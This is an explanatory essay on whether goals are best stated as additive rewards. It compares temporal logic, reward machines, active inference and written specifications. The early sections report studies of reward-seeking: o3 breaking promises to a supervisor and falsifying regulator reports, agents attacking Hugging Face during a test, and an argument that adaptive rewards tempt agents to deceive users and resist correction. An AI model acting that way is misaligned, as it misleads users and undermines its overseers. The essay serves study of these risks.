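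Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At the late stage of training, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At the early stage, the rates were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

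The researchers also compared two models with versions that other researchers had trained to hack rewards:

| Model and behaviour | Less reward training | More reward training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 run, breaking a promise | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, coding style | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, coding style | 2 points | 15 points |

Each number is the gap between the two opposite beliefs, in percentage points. For o3, the columns show the early and late stages of one run. For the other two models, they show the original model and the version trained to hack.

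These results refute the strong claim that training never makes reward an aim, but fit the weaker claim that it needn't. The early o3 model depended much less on its beliefs about the grader, and Kimi K2.5 barely depended on them even after training to hack. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports trying the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the effect did not appear.

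The late o3 model followed a learned idea of what graders like, much as Turner's robot follows a learned idea of rubbish. It was also not pursuing reward in the literal sense, since the documents were false and writing single quotes in place of double ones earned it nothing. This is worse for a designer than a harmless habit, because the idea applies to any task and leads the model to behave well only where it expects a grader to approve.

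Meinke cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of how badly this can carry over to new situations. OpenAI agents attacked the platform during a cybersecurity test. Training had surely never rewarded attacking it, so Meinke attributes the break-in to a general pursuit of high reward.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If training sometimes produces reward-seekers and sometimes doesn't, the useful question is which conditions favour them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics. A behaviour spreads during training according to how common it already is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. For a method that scores several answers to each task against one another, the rule is

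growth per batch = k × (share of attempts that show the behaviour) × (their average advantage)

where growth is on a logarithmic scale and k is a constant that the report's authors estimated from a single run. They could predict changes in behaviour more accurately this way than from how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning began.

The rule suggests why variety matters. Suppose training mixes n kinds of task equally. A habit that suits one kind appears in 20% of attempts at it, which is 20%/n of all attempts. Guessing what the grader will reward appears in only 1% of attempts, but at every kind of task. If both bring the same advantage, guessing grows faster than the habit at first only when n is above 20. If guessing starts at 0.1%, n must be above 200. *Physics of RL* reports a similar relation in its own toy model, where the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the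 more varied training has to be for it to prevail. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the paper tests it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

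Variety by itself also favours useful general skills, such as arithmetic, that work across many environments. The o3 results do not test the prediction, because they compare more training with less, not varied training with narrow training. Designers usually add more kinds of task when an agent has learned a crude stand-in for its goal, such as running to the right instead of collecting a coin. If the prediction is right, this could replace the crude stand-in with a more capable one.

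### Rewards that adapt to the user

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a different way to choose rewards. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with *grounded* rewards that measure the consequences of the agents' actions. A health assistant's reward could be based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and a language tutor's on exam results. A neural network would combine these signals according to the user's stated goal and keep adjusting the combination in response to the user's feedback, so a little feedback could direct a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton think these adjustments could also correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use up the world's resources, signs of human concern would change its reward.

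This avoids one assumption of the catastrophe theorem, that the designer fixes the reward in advance. Marklund and colleagues name continual learning of preferences as a promising remedy. It also resembles the gardener's evening visit to the pond.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the agent can influence the visit. Suppose a fitness coach earns 5 points a day in approval by helping honestly and 10 by exaggerating the user's progress. A user who finds out will correct the reward, and the coach will go back to 5. If hiding the exaggeration takes away 1 point a day, the coach can still earn 9. The planned correction therefore gives the agent a reason to deceive the user, and a capable enough agent might pressure the user or prevent the correction.

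Byrnes accepts that developers can usually fix the cheating they see in present systems by adjusting the reward and training again, as Rosu and Wang did. He expects this to fail once agents can hide what they are doing or take irreversible steps. He doesn't think it matters much whether the agent reasons about reward explicitly, since an agent with a habit of manipulating users is just as dangerous as one that calculates the benefit.

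Silver and Sutton's proposal would work best where the user can check the result independently, as with an exam the tutor cannot influence, and worst where the user's approval is the only measure. The o3 results make Byrnes's worry more credible, because a model that breaks a promise to satisfy an imagined grader might well mislead a user whose approval sets its reward. But nobody has yet shown how often an agent trained on adaptive rewards would mislead its users.

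### Flaws in the hypothesis and flaws in its use

The formal results on reward hacking cannot refute the cost hypothesis, because each assumes a true reward that expresses what the designer wants. They show how hard it is to write that reward down. Byrnes doesn't reject rewards either, and hopes that one modelled on human social instincts could give an AI something like compassion.

A trained agent that pursues something other than minimising the specified cost doesn't refute the hypothesis, and neither would a badly built controller. The late o3 model broke its promises because of what training had produced, but keeping promises is still optimal under a cost that penalises breaking them.

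A designer may want an agent to keep promises because it is honest rather than because it expects a grader to check. A cost on behaviour can distinguish these motives if they lead to different behaviour in at least one situation. An agent that is honest only under supervision will lie when it thinks nobody is watching, and a cost that covers those situations will penalise the lie. However, training can apply the penalty only where a grader is present. If two agents would behave identically in every possible situation, the designer's preference between them isn't about behaviour, and the hypothesis makes no claim about it.

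Sutton's version is easier to challenge, because it says that goals can *usefully* be understood as maximising a reward. The gardener's robot did best when it stopped at 5 litres, halfway to the maximum of its written reward. If designers of powerful agents can get good results only by stopping them short of the maximum, the written reward guides training, and the goal lies partly in the decision about when to stop.

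## Proposed replacements, and why none has become the standard

If a written reward captures a goal as badly as the gardener's did, the designer could state the goal in another form, such as a logical formula or a page of English. Researchers have proposed many such forms, and it helps to ask of each one what it can express that an additive cost cannot, how a program computes behaviour from it, and whether that computation turns it back into an additive cost.

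### Temporal logic and reward machines

Suppose the delivery robot must visit cell A, then visit cell B, and never enter cell C. *Linear temporal logic* states tasks like this as formulas that are true or false of a whole history. It adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The robot's task becomes

(eventually (A and eventually B)) and (always not C)

The robot's score is the probability that its history makes the formula true. To compute behaviour, a program first converts the formula into a small automaton that keeps track of progress:

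| Progress so far | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | Waiting for B | No change | Failed |
| Waiting for B | No change | Done | Failed |
| Done | No change | No change | Failed |
| Failed | No change | No change | No change |

"Done" is provisional, because the robot can still enter C later.

A *reward machine* is an automaton of this kind with rewards attached to its moves. In this example, the move from "waiting for B" to "done" earns 1, the move from "done" to "failed" earns −1, and every other move earns 0. Without discounting, the total reward is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, so the expected total equals the probability of success. On a grid of 100 cells, the robot needs at most 400 combined states, and the Bellman equation still applies. For this task, the formula is a convenient notation for an additive cost with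 state augmentation.

Discounting can make a reward machine rank policies differently from the formula. Suppose a safe plan always reaches B at step 10, and a quick plan reaches it at step 5 but enters C on the way one time in five. The safe plan is more likely to satisfy the formula, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth about 0.35 and the quick plan about 0.47. With a factor of 0.99, the safe plan is worth more. But Subramani and colleagues prove that in some environments no reward machine with a fixed factor below 1 can reproduce a formula's ranking of policies.

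This happens because a tiny change in a policy changes its discounted total only slightly, while the probability that a formula holds can jump. A robot that enters C with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every step will eventually enter it, so "never C" has a probability of 0, compared with 1 for a robot that runs no risk of entering C. Yet with a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for the first visit to C, the expected discounted penalty for the risky robot is only about 0.01.

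Some formulas are hard to turn into rewards even without a discount. No finite number of steps can settle whether a robot has satisfied "keep returning to A for ever", so no single step can earn the reward for success. An engineer who knows the environment can find the states from which the robot can return for ever with certainty, and then maximise the probability of reaching one of them. This objective is additive again, but it includes facts about the environment that the formula left out.

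Formulas also leave out distinctions that costs express easily. A robot that reaches B in 7 steps and one that takes 7,000 both satisfy the formula, so an engineer who cares about speed or effort still needs a numerical cost. Subramani and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, no formula can put three deterministic policies in strict order, because each policy scores either 0 or 1.

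Logic combines goals better than a sum does. Joining "reach A" and "avoid C" with "and" requires both, whereas adding two rewards lets the agent give up some of one for more of the other. Abel and Ho illustrate why the goals must be combined before computing behaviour. One rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and another wants the large cheese and a small pink one, so each makes a different detour. Averaging their routes could send a rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones.

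### Objectives about how often the agent visits states

An expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each step, whereas a *general utility* can be any function of those frequencies. For example, it can be highest when a robot spreads its time evenly over a building or matches the frequencies in a demonstration.

Suppose a guard robot spends a fraction x of its time in the first of two rooms, and the designer's cost is x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest at x = 1/2. Giving each room a fixed cost per step cannot make this even split the only optimum. If the rooms' costs differ, the robot does best by always staying in the room with the lower cost, and if they are the same, every split is equally good.

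A program can still find the even split by solving a series of ordinary problems. The slope of the objective gives each room a temporary cost, 2x for the first and 2(1 − x) for the second. If the robot spends 80% of its time in the first room, the temporary costs are 1.6 and 0.4, so the best response is to stay in the second. Giving that response and the current behaviour equal weight brings x to 0.4. The costs are then 0.8 and 1.2, so the best response is to stay in the first room, and giving it a weight of one third brings x to 0.6. Repeating this with smaller and smaller weights brings x towards one half.

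At one half, both temporary costs are 1 and every policy is optimal. The program has used additive costs throughout, but the last one doesn't identify the behaviour, just as the right price for accidents didn't identify the best mixture of delivery routes.

This method needs a bowl-shaped objective. Subramani and colleagues give an example without that shape, where the goal is to make an outcome at least 50% likely and a higher probability earns no extra credit. The score is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a program can't use it to find improvements. Averaging a score over histories can't express this goal either, because any score that favours the outcome also favours making it more than 50% likely.

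Like Miura's limits, average frequencies don't account for what happens in any one run. A guard that tosses a coin once and then stays in one room for ever meets the target on average. Someone who wants both rooms watched every night therefore has to judge whole histories instead.

### Combining rewards by other rules

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* keeps the states and rewards the same but changes how the rewards are combined. It defines each rule for combining them by a starting value, an update that takes in one more reward and, for some rules, a final calculation. For the maximum, the starting value is minus infinity, and each update keeps the larger number. For the mean, the updates track the count and sum of the rewards, and the final calculation divides the sum by the count. For the range, the updates track the largest and smallest rewards, and the final calculation subtracts the smallest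 from the largest. The paper treats variance and the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment returns that penalises volatility, in the same way.

These rules can be computed backwards from the end of a history, as in the Bellman equation, which makes it easy to evaluate a fixed policy. Finding the best policy can be harder. Suppose one continuation brings a single reward of 4 and another brings three rewards of 5. The second has the higher mean, but if the agent has already earned one reward of 10, the first gives an overall mean of 7 and the second only 6.25. The best continuation therefore depends on the past, so an agent that wants the best overall mean must remember the number of rewards it has received and their sum. Once these are in the state, an ordinary reward on the final step can express the same objective.

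Another problem arises when outcomes are random. Suppose a chemist can test either two compounds that each score 0 or 10 with even odds, or one compound that always scores 6. The better of the two risky compounds scores 7.5 on average, but the larger of their average scores is 5. According to the paper, an early method from 2006 confused these two quantities, and in this example that mistake would favour the compound that always scores 6. The paper derives its own equations for both random and deterministic environments and tests them on a range of tasks, including choosing an investment portfolio.

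### Feasibility without a reward

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, drop the reward function altogether. For each state and action, the designer supplies f, the probability of completing the goal at that step, and c, the probability of breaking no constraint. The agent maximises the *feasibility* κ, which is the probability of completing the goal without first breaking a constraint:

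κ(x) = max over a of [ f c + (1 − f) c E κ(x′) ]

The product f c covers success at this step, and (1 − f) c covers carrying on safely. Among actions with the same feasibility, the agent takes the one that should finish soonest.

Ringstrom and Schrater object to rewards mainly because an expected total doesn't show what will happen. A total of −12 might mean twelve uneventful steps at −1 each, or a 4% risk of an accident with a reward of −300. Their method records the probability of each success and failure, with its place and time. A planner can then chain these records. If one skill fetches a key with probability 0.9, and another then opens a door with probability 0.8, the pair succeeds 72% of the time. The planner can also add up the times to check whether the agent will run out of water. In their main example, a honey badger has to take honey and flowers to a friend without waking a bear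 or dying of thirst. The method calculates that the plan has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of breaking a constraint.

Chaining can also shorten the search for a plan. In another example, a task made up of three errands pays one dollar, and the agent needs ten dollars. Searching over single errands covers sequences of thirty errands, of which there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. If the agent can also choose the whole task as one action, it can reach ten dollars in ten choices among four options, which leaves about a million sequences.

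But the feasibility equation is effectively a Bellman equation. If f c is the reward and (1 − f) c is a discount that varies from step to step, it has the same form as the utility in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. A designer would get the same feasibility by giving a reward of 1 for completing the goal and 0 for anything else, and ending the run at the first broken constraint. Ringstrom and Schrater show that their method agrees with ordinary shortest-path cost minimisation when there is one goal and nothing is random. Their proposal changes what the agent stores and can reuse much more than what a designer can specify.

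### Active inference

*Active inference* comes from theoretical neuroscience and treats an agent as a predictor that acts to make its predictions come true. The designer supplies a *goal distribution* g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent should seek. In the formulation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, the agent picks the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*:

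Σ E[ −log g(x) ] − Σ I(z; x)

Here x is the observation at each step, and I(z; x) is how much information about the hidden state z the agent expects to gain from x.

The part that contains g is an additive cost, which is higher for observations that are less probable under g. If g gives "dry" a probability of 95.3% and "wet" 4.7%, their costs are about 0.05 and 3.05, so getting wet costs about 3 more than staying dry. Levine points out that the translation also works in reverse, because any bounded utility on observations can be written as log g plus a constant. The constant adds the same amount to every run's total, since every run here has the same number of steps.

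An ordinary cost lacks the information term. An agent that planned perfectly would seek information only when it expected to benefit later. Levine describes the term as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation, because it is calculated only one step ahead.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, evaluate the substitute by the agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. They prove that the standard version can keep losing reward at a steady rate when the reward function is fixed. One reason is that it chooses its actions partly at random, and the randomness never decreases. A version that always takes its top-rated action can also fail. In an environment with four states and two actions, it permanently abandons the best action with probability at least 1 in 24.

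It does so because the information bonus shrinks too fast. After n trials of an action, the bonus is roughly proportional to 1/n, but the likely error in the agent's estimate is proportional to 1/√n. Leaving constants aside, the bonus is 0.01 and the error 0.1 after 100 trials, and after 10,000 they are 0.0001 and 0.01. If bad luck makes the best action look poor early on, the bonus soon becomes too small to make the agent try it again. Multiplying the bonus by a larger constant only postpones the problem. Using its square root instead, suitably scaled, solves the problem, and regret then grows only as the square root of time. Even so, the guarantee is no better than one the agent could get by counting how often it has tried each action.

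The corrected bonus does better when someone chooses each new goal after seeing the agent's data. Kandemir and Çelikok compare it with Bayes-UCBVI, which allows only for errors in the value of the current goal. Someone who has seen the data can choose a goal that exploits errors Bayes-UCBVI misses, whereas the corrected bonus allows for every possible goal at once, as some older methods also do. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this protection multiplies the regret by 100 on the hardest problems with 10,000 states. An agent that also learned from its past goals could in principle reduce that factor to 10, but in active inference the goals are given and the agent learns nothing from them.

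Kandemir and Çelikok compute behaviour with a Bellman equation that adds the information term to the reward. That term depends on the agent's record of past trials, so including the record in the state makes the term an ordinary reward, as with other rewards for learning. As a way to specify behaviour, active inference adds little to the cost hypothesis. Its distinctive part is a method of exploration, which the theorems show needs correcting.

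### Specifications in ordinary language

Language models can follow goals written in English. OpenAI's public Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave.

A text can give reasons and exceptions, and people can argue about it before anyone trains a model. In principle, a cost could reproduce every choice the text implies, but nobody could write out all the numbers. But no algorithm computes behaviour directly from a text. A trained model can read one and act on it, but it learned to do so in training. As Levine notes, the dominant technique for training agents is reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. A grader, such as a reward model or a model applying a rubric, therefore has to score how well each answer fits the text. If one answer is franker and another kinder, the scores set a trade-off between frankness and kindness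 that the text may have left open.

Developers can also train a model to imitate good examples, which needs no grader. Training still minimises a sum of penalties, one for each word or word fragment in the examples, and each penalty is larger when the model gave that word or fragment a lower probability. The sum measures how well the model predicts the examples, but not the consequences of what the model does.

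Levine describes how translating words into scores can go wrong. Designers want a recommendation system to benefit its users, but they leave "benefit" undefined and measure the time people spend on the platform. Content that makes people angry or anxious then scores well. A written specification is more useful as a check on the reward than as a replacement for it. It can help someone catch this problem because it provides a standard other than the score for judging the system.

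### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues worked out which ways of stating an objective can do the work of which others. They took 17 formalisms and considered all 289 ordered pairs. For each pair, they proved whether or not one formalism can express every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. In this table, each row can express everything in the rows above it, and more:

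| Formalism | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | By an expected discounted sum |
| Reward machine | By the same sum, with a finite memory |
| Function of histories | By the average of any score for whole histories |
| Function of visit frequencies | By any score computed from the frequencies |
| Ranking of visit frequencies | By any ranking, including rankings that no score can reproduce |
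| Ranking of policies | By any ranking at all |

Temporal logic is also a special case of a function of histories. Five practical formalisms can each express a ranking that none of the other four can: temporal logic, reward machines, long-run average reward, rewards with a term for how random the agent's choices are, and functions of a single expected total. A designer therefore can't simply pick the most expressive one.

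Functions of visit frequencies rank above functions of histories only because the comparison is limited to policies without memory, for which the visit frequencies determine how likely every history is. The comparison therefore excludes the guard that tosses a coin once and remembers the result.

Some of the results depend on extreme constructions. Suppose the discount factor is 0.1 and every reward is a digit from 0 to 8. Rewards of 7, 3 and 1 then give a discounted total of 7.31, so the total only stores the sequence of rewards, and another function can assign any score to that sequence. Similarly, expressing every function of visit frequencies with several reward totals may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 40,000 rewards for a grid of 100 cells and four actions.

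Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, but did not prove it, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to later work. Their suspicion is easy to justify for the last row of the table. If the ranking follows no pattern, a program has to check every policy, and even a small environment can have a million policies. Some objectives from the higher rows, such as the even split between two rooms, can still be easy.

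The comparison concerns rankings of all policies because training often stops before finding the best one. It therefore tests Sutton's claim more than the cost hypothesis.

### Why the additive cost has lasted

The usual explanation, that sums permit dynamic programming, can't be the whole one. It explains why researchers use sums rather than arbitrary rankings better than it explains why they use the discounted sum rather than its close relatives. Abel and Ho write that the history of rewards has had much more to do with ease of computation than with what rewards can express, and suggest that researchers may have chosen the rules for combining rewards to keep the computation simple. The failures of the worst jolt and the mean reward support this, since the Bellman equation needed extra memory in both cases. But Abel and Ho also list 11 ways of stating goals, five of which support dynamic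 programming while expressing more than a Markov reward does. Average reward is one of the five, although they note that it is harder to compute than a discounted sum.

A single number also makes training and comparison easier. Many learning programs improve a policy by small adjustments, and Subramani and colleagues prove that a discounted total responds smoothly to them. The probability that a formula holds can jump after a small adjustment, and a threshold doesn't indicate which direction to adjust in. A single number can also rank any two systems, whereas separate scores for speed and safety may not. Levine describes one measure that researchers use to compare very different agents, the length of task at which an agent succeeds about half the time. It had reached about sixteen hours on a set of software tasks by May 2026. This measure is a single number, but it isn't a sum of rewards.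 Training on one score for a whole answer doesn't require adding up steps either, so these advantages explain the use of numerical scores better than the use of additive costs.

Another advantage is that people can design the goal and the algorithm separately. An engineer can change the penalty for a puddle without rewriting the program that finds the route, and a better program can use the old costs. The separation is imperfect, because the short-sighted bird needed a reward that suited its limitations, and some costs made a robot arm much easier to control than others did. Rules other than sums also allow this separation. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* changed the combining rule inside three standard learning algorithms and kept their basic structure.

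The best-supported explanation is that most rivals can be compiled into a cost on a larger state. Anyone can check this by construction, as with the automaton for A, B and C, the feasibility equation and the goal distribution. A rival that succeeds this way uses the standard algorithms, so its success doesn't displace the additive cost. The main exceptions are objectives that require a mixture, such as the even split between rooms. Compilation doesn't explain why people still write costs by hand, though. Designers could write formulas and let a compiler produce the rewards, just as most programmers write in a high-level language and let a compiler produce the machine code.

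Habit may partly explain that. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues observe that researchers often start from the reward hypothesis and frame the rest of the field around it. They compare its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption about what machines can compute that underlies computer science. But they say the hypothesis doesn't really deserve to be called a dogma, because its supporters state it openly and it has led to many of the field's best results. The unspoken habits they criticise are modelling environments rather than agents, and treating learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution. On rewards, they ask only that researchers recognise the limits and stay open to other ways to express goals.

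Their evidence for habit is their own knowledge of the field, and they don't measure how much habit matters. Subramani and colleagues provide some indirect support, since they found only preliminary work on learning people's objectives in forms such as temporal logic and reward machines. Habit could explain that, but so could low demand. The history of control engineering suggests that habit isn't decisive. Control engineers have used additive costs since the 1950s, but they also adopted hard limits and worst-case design once they had workable methods for computing controllers from them.
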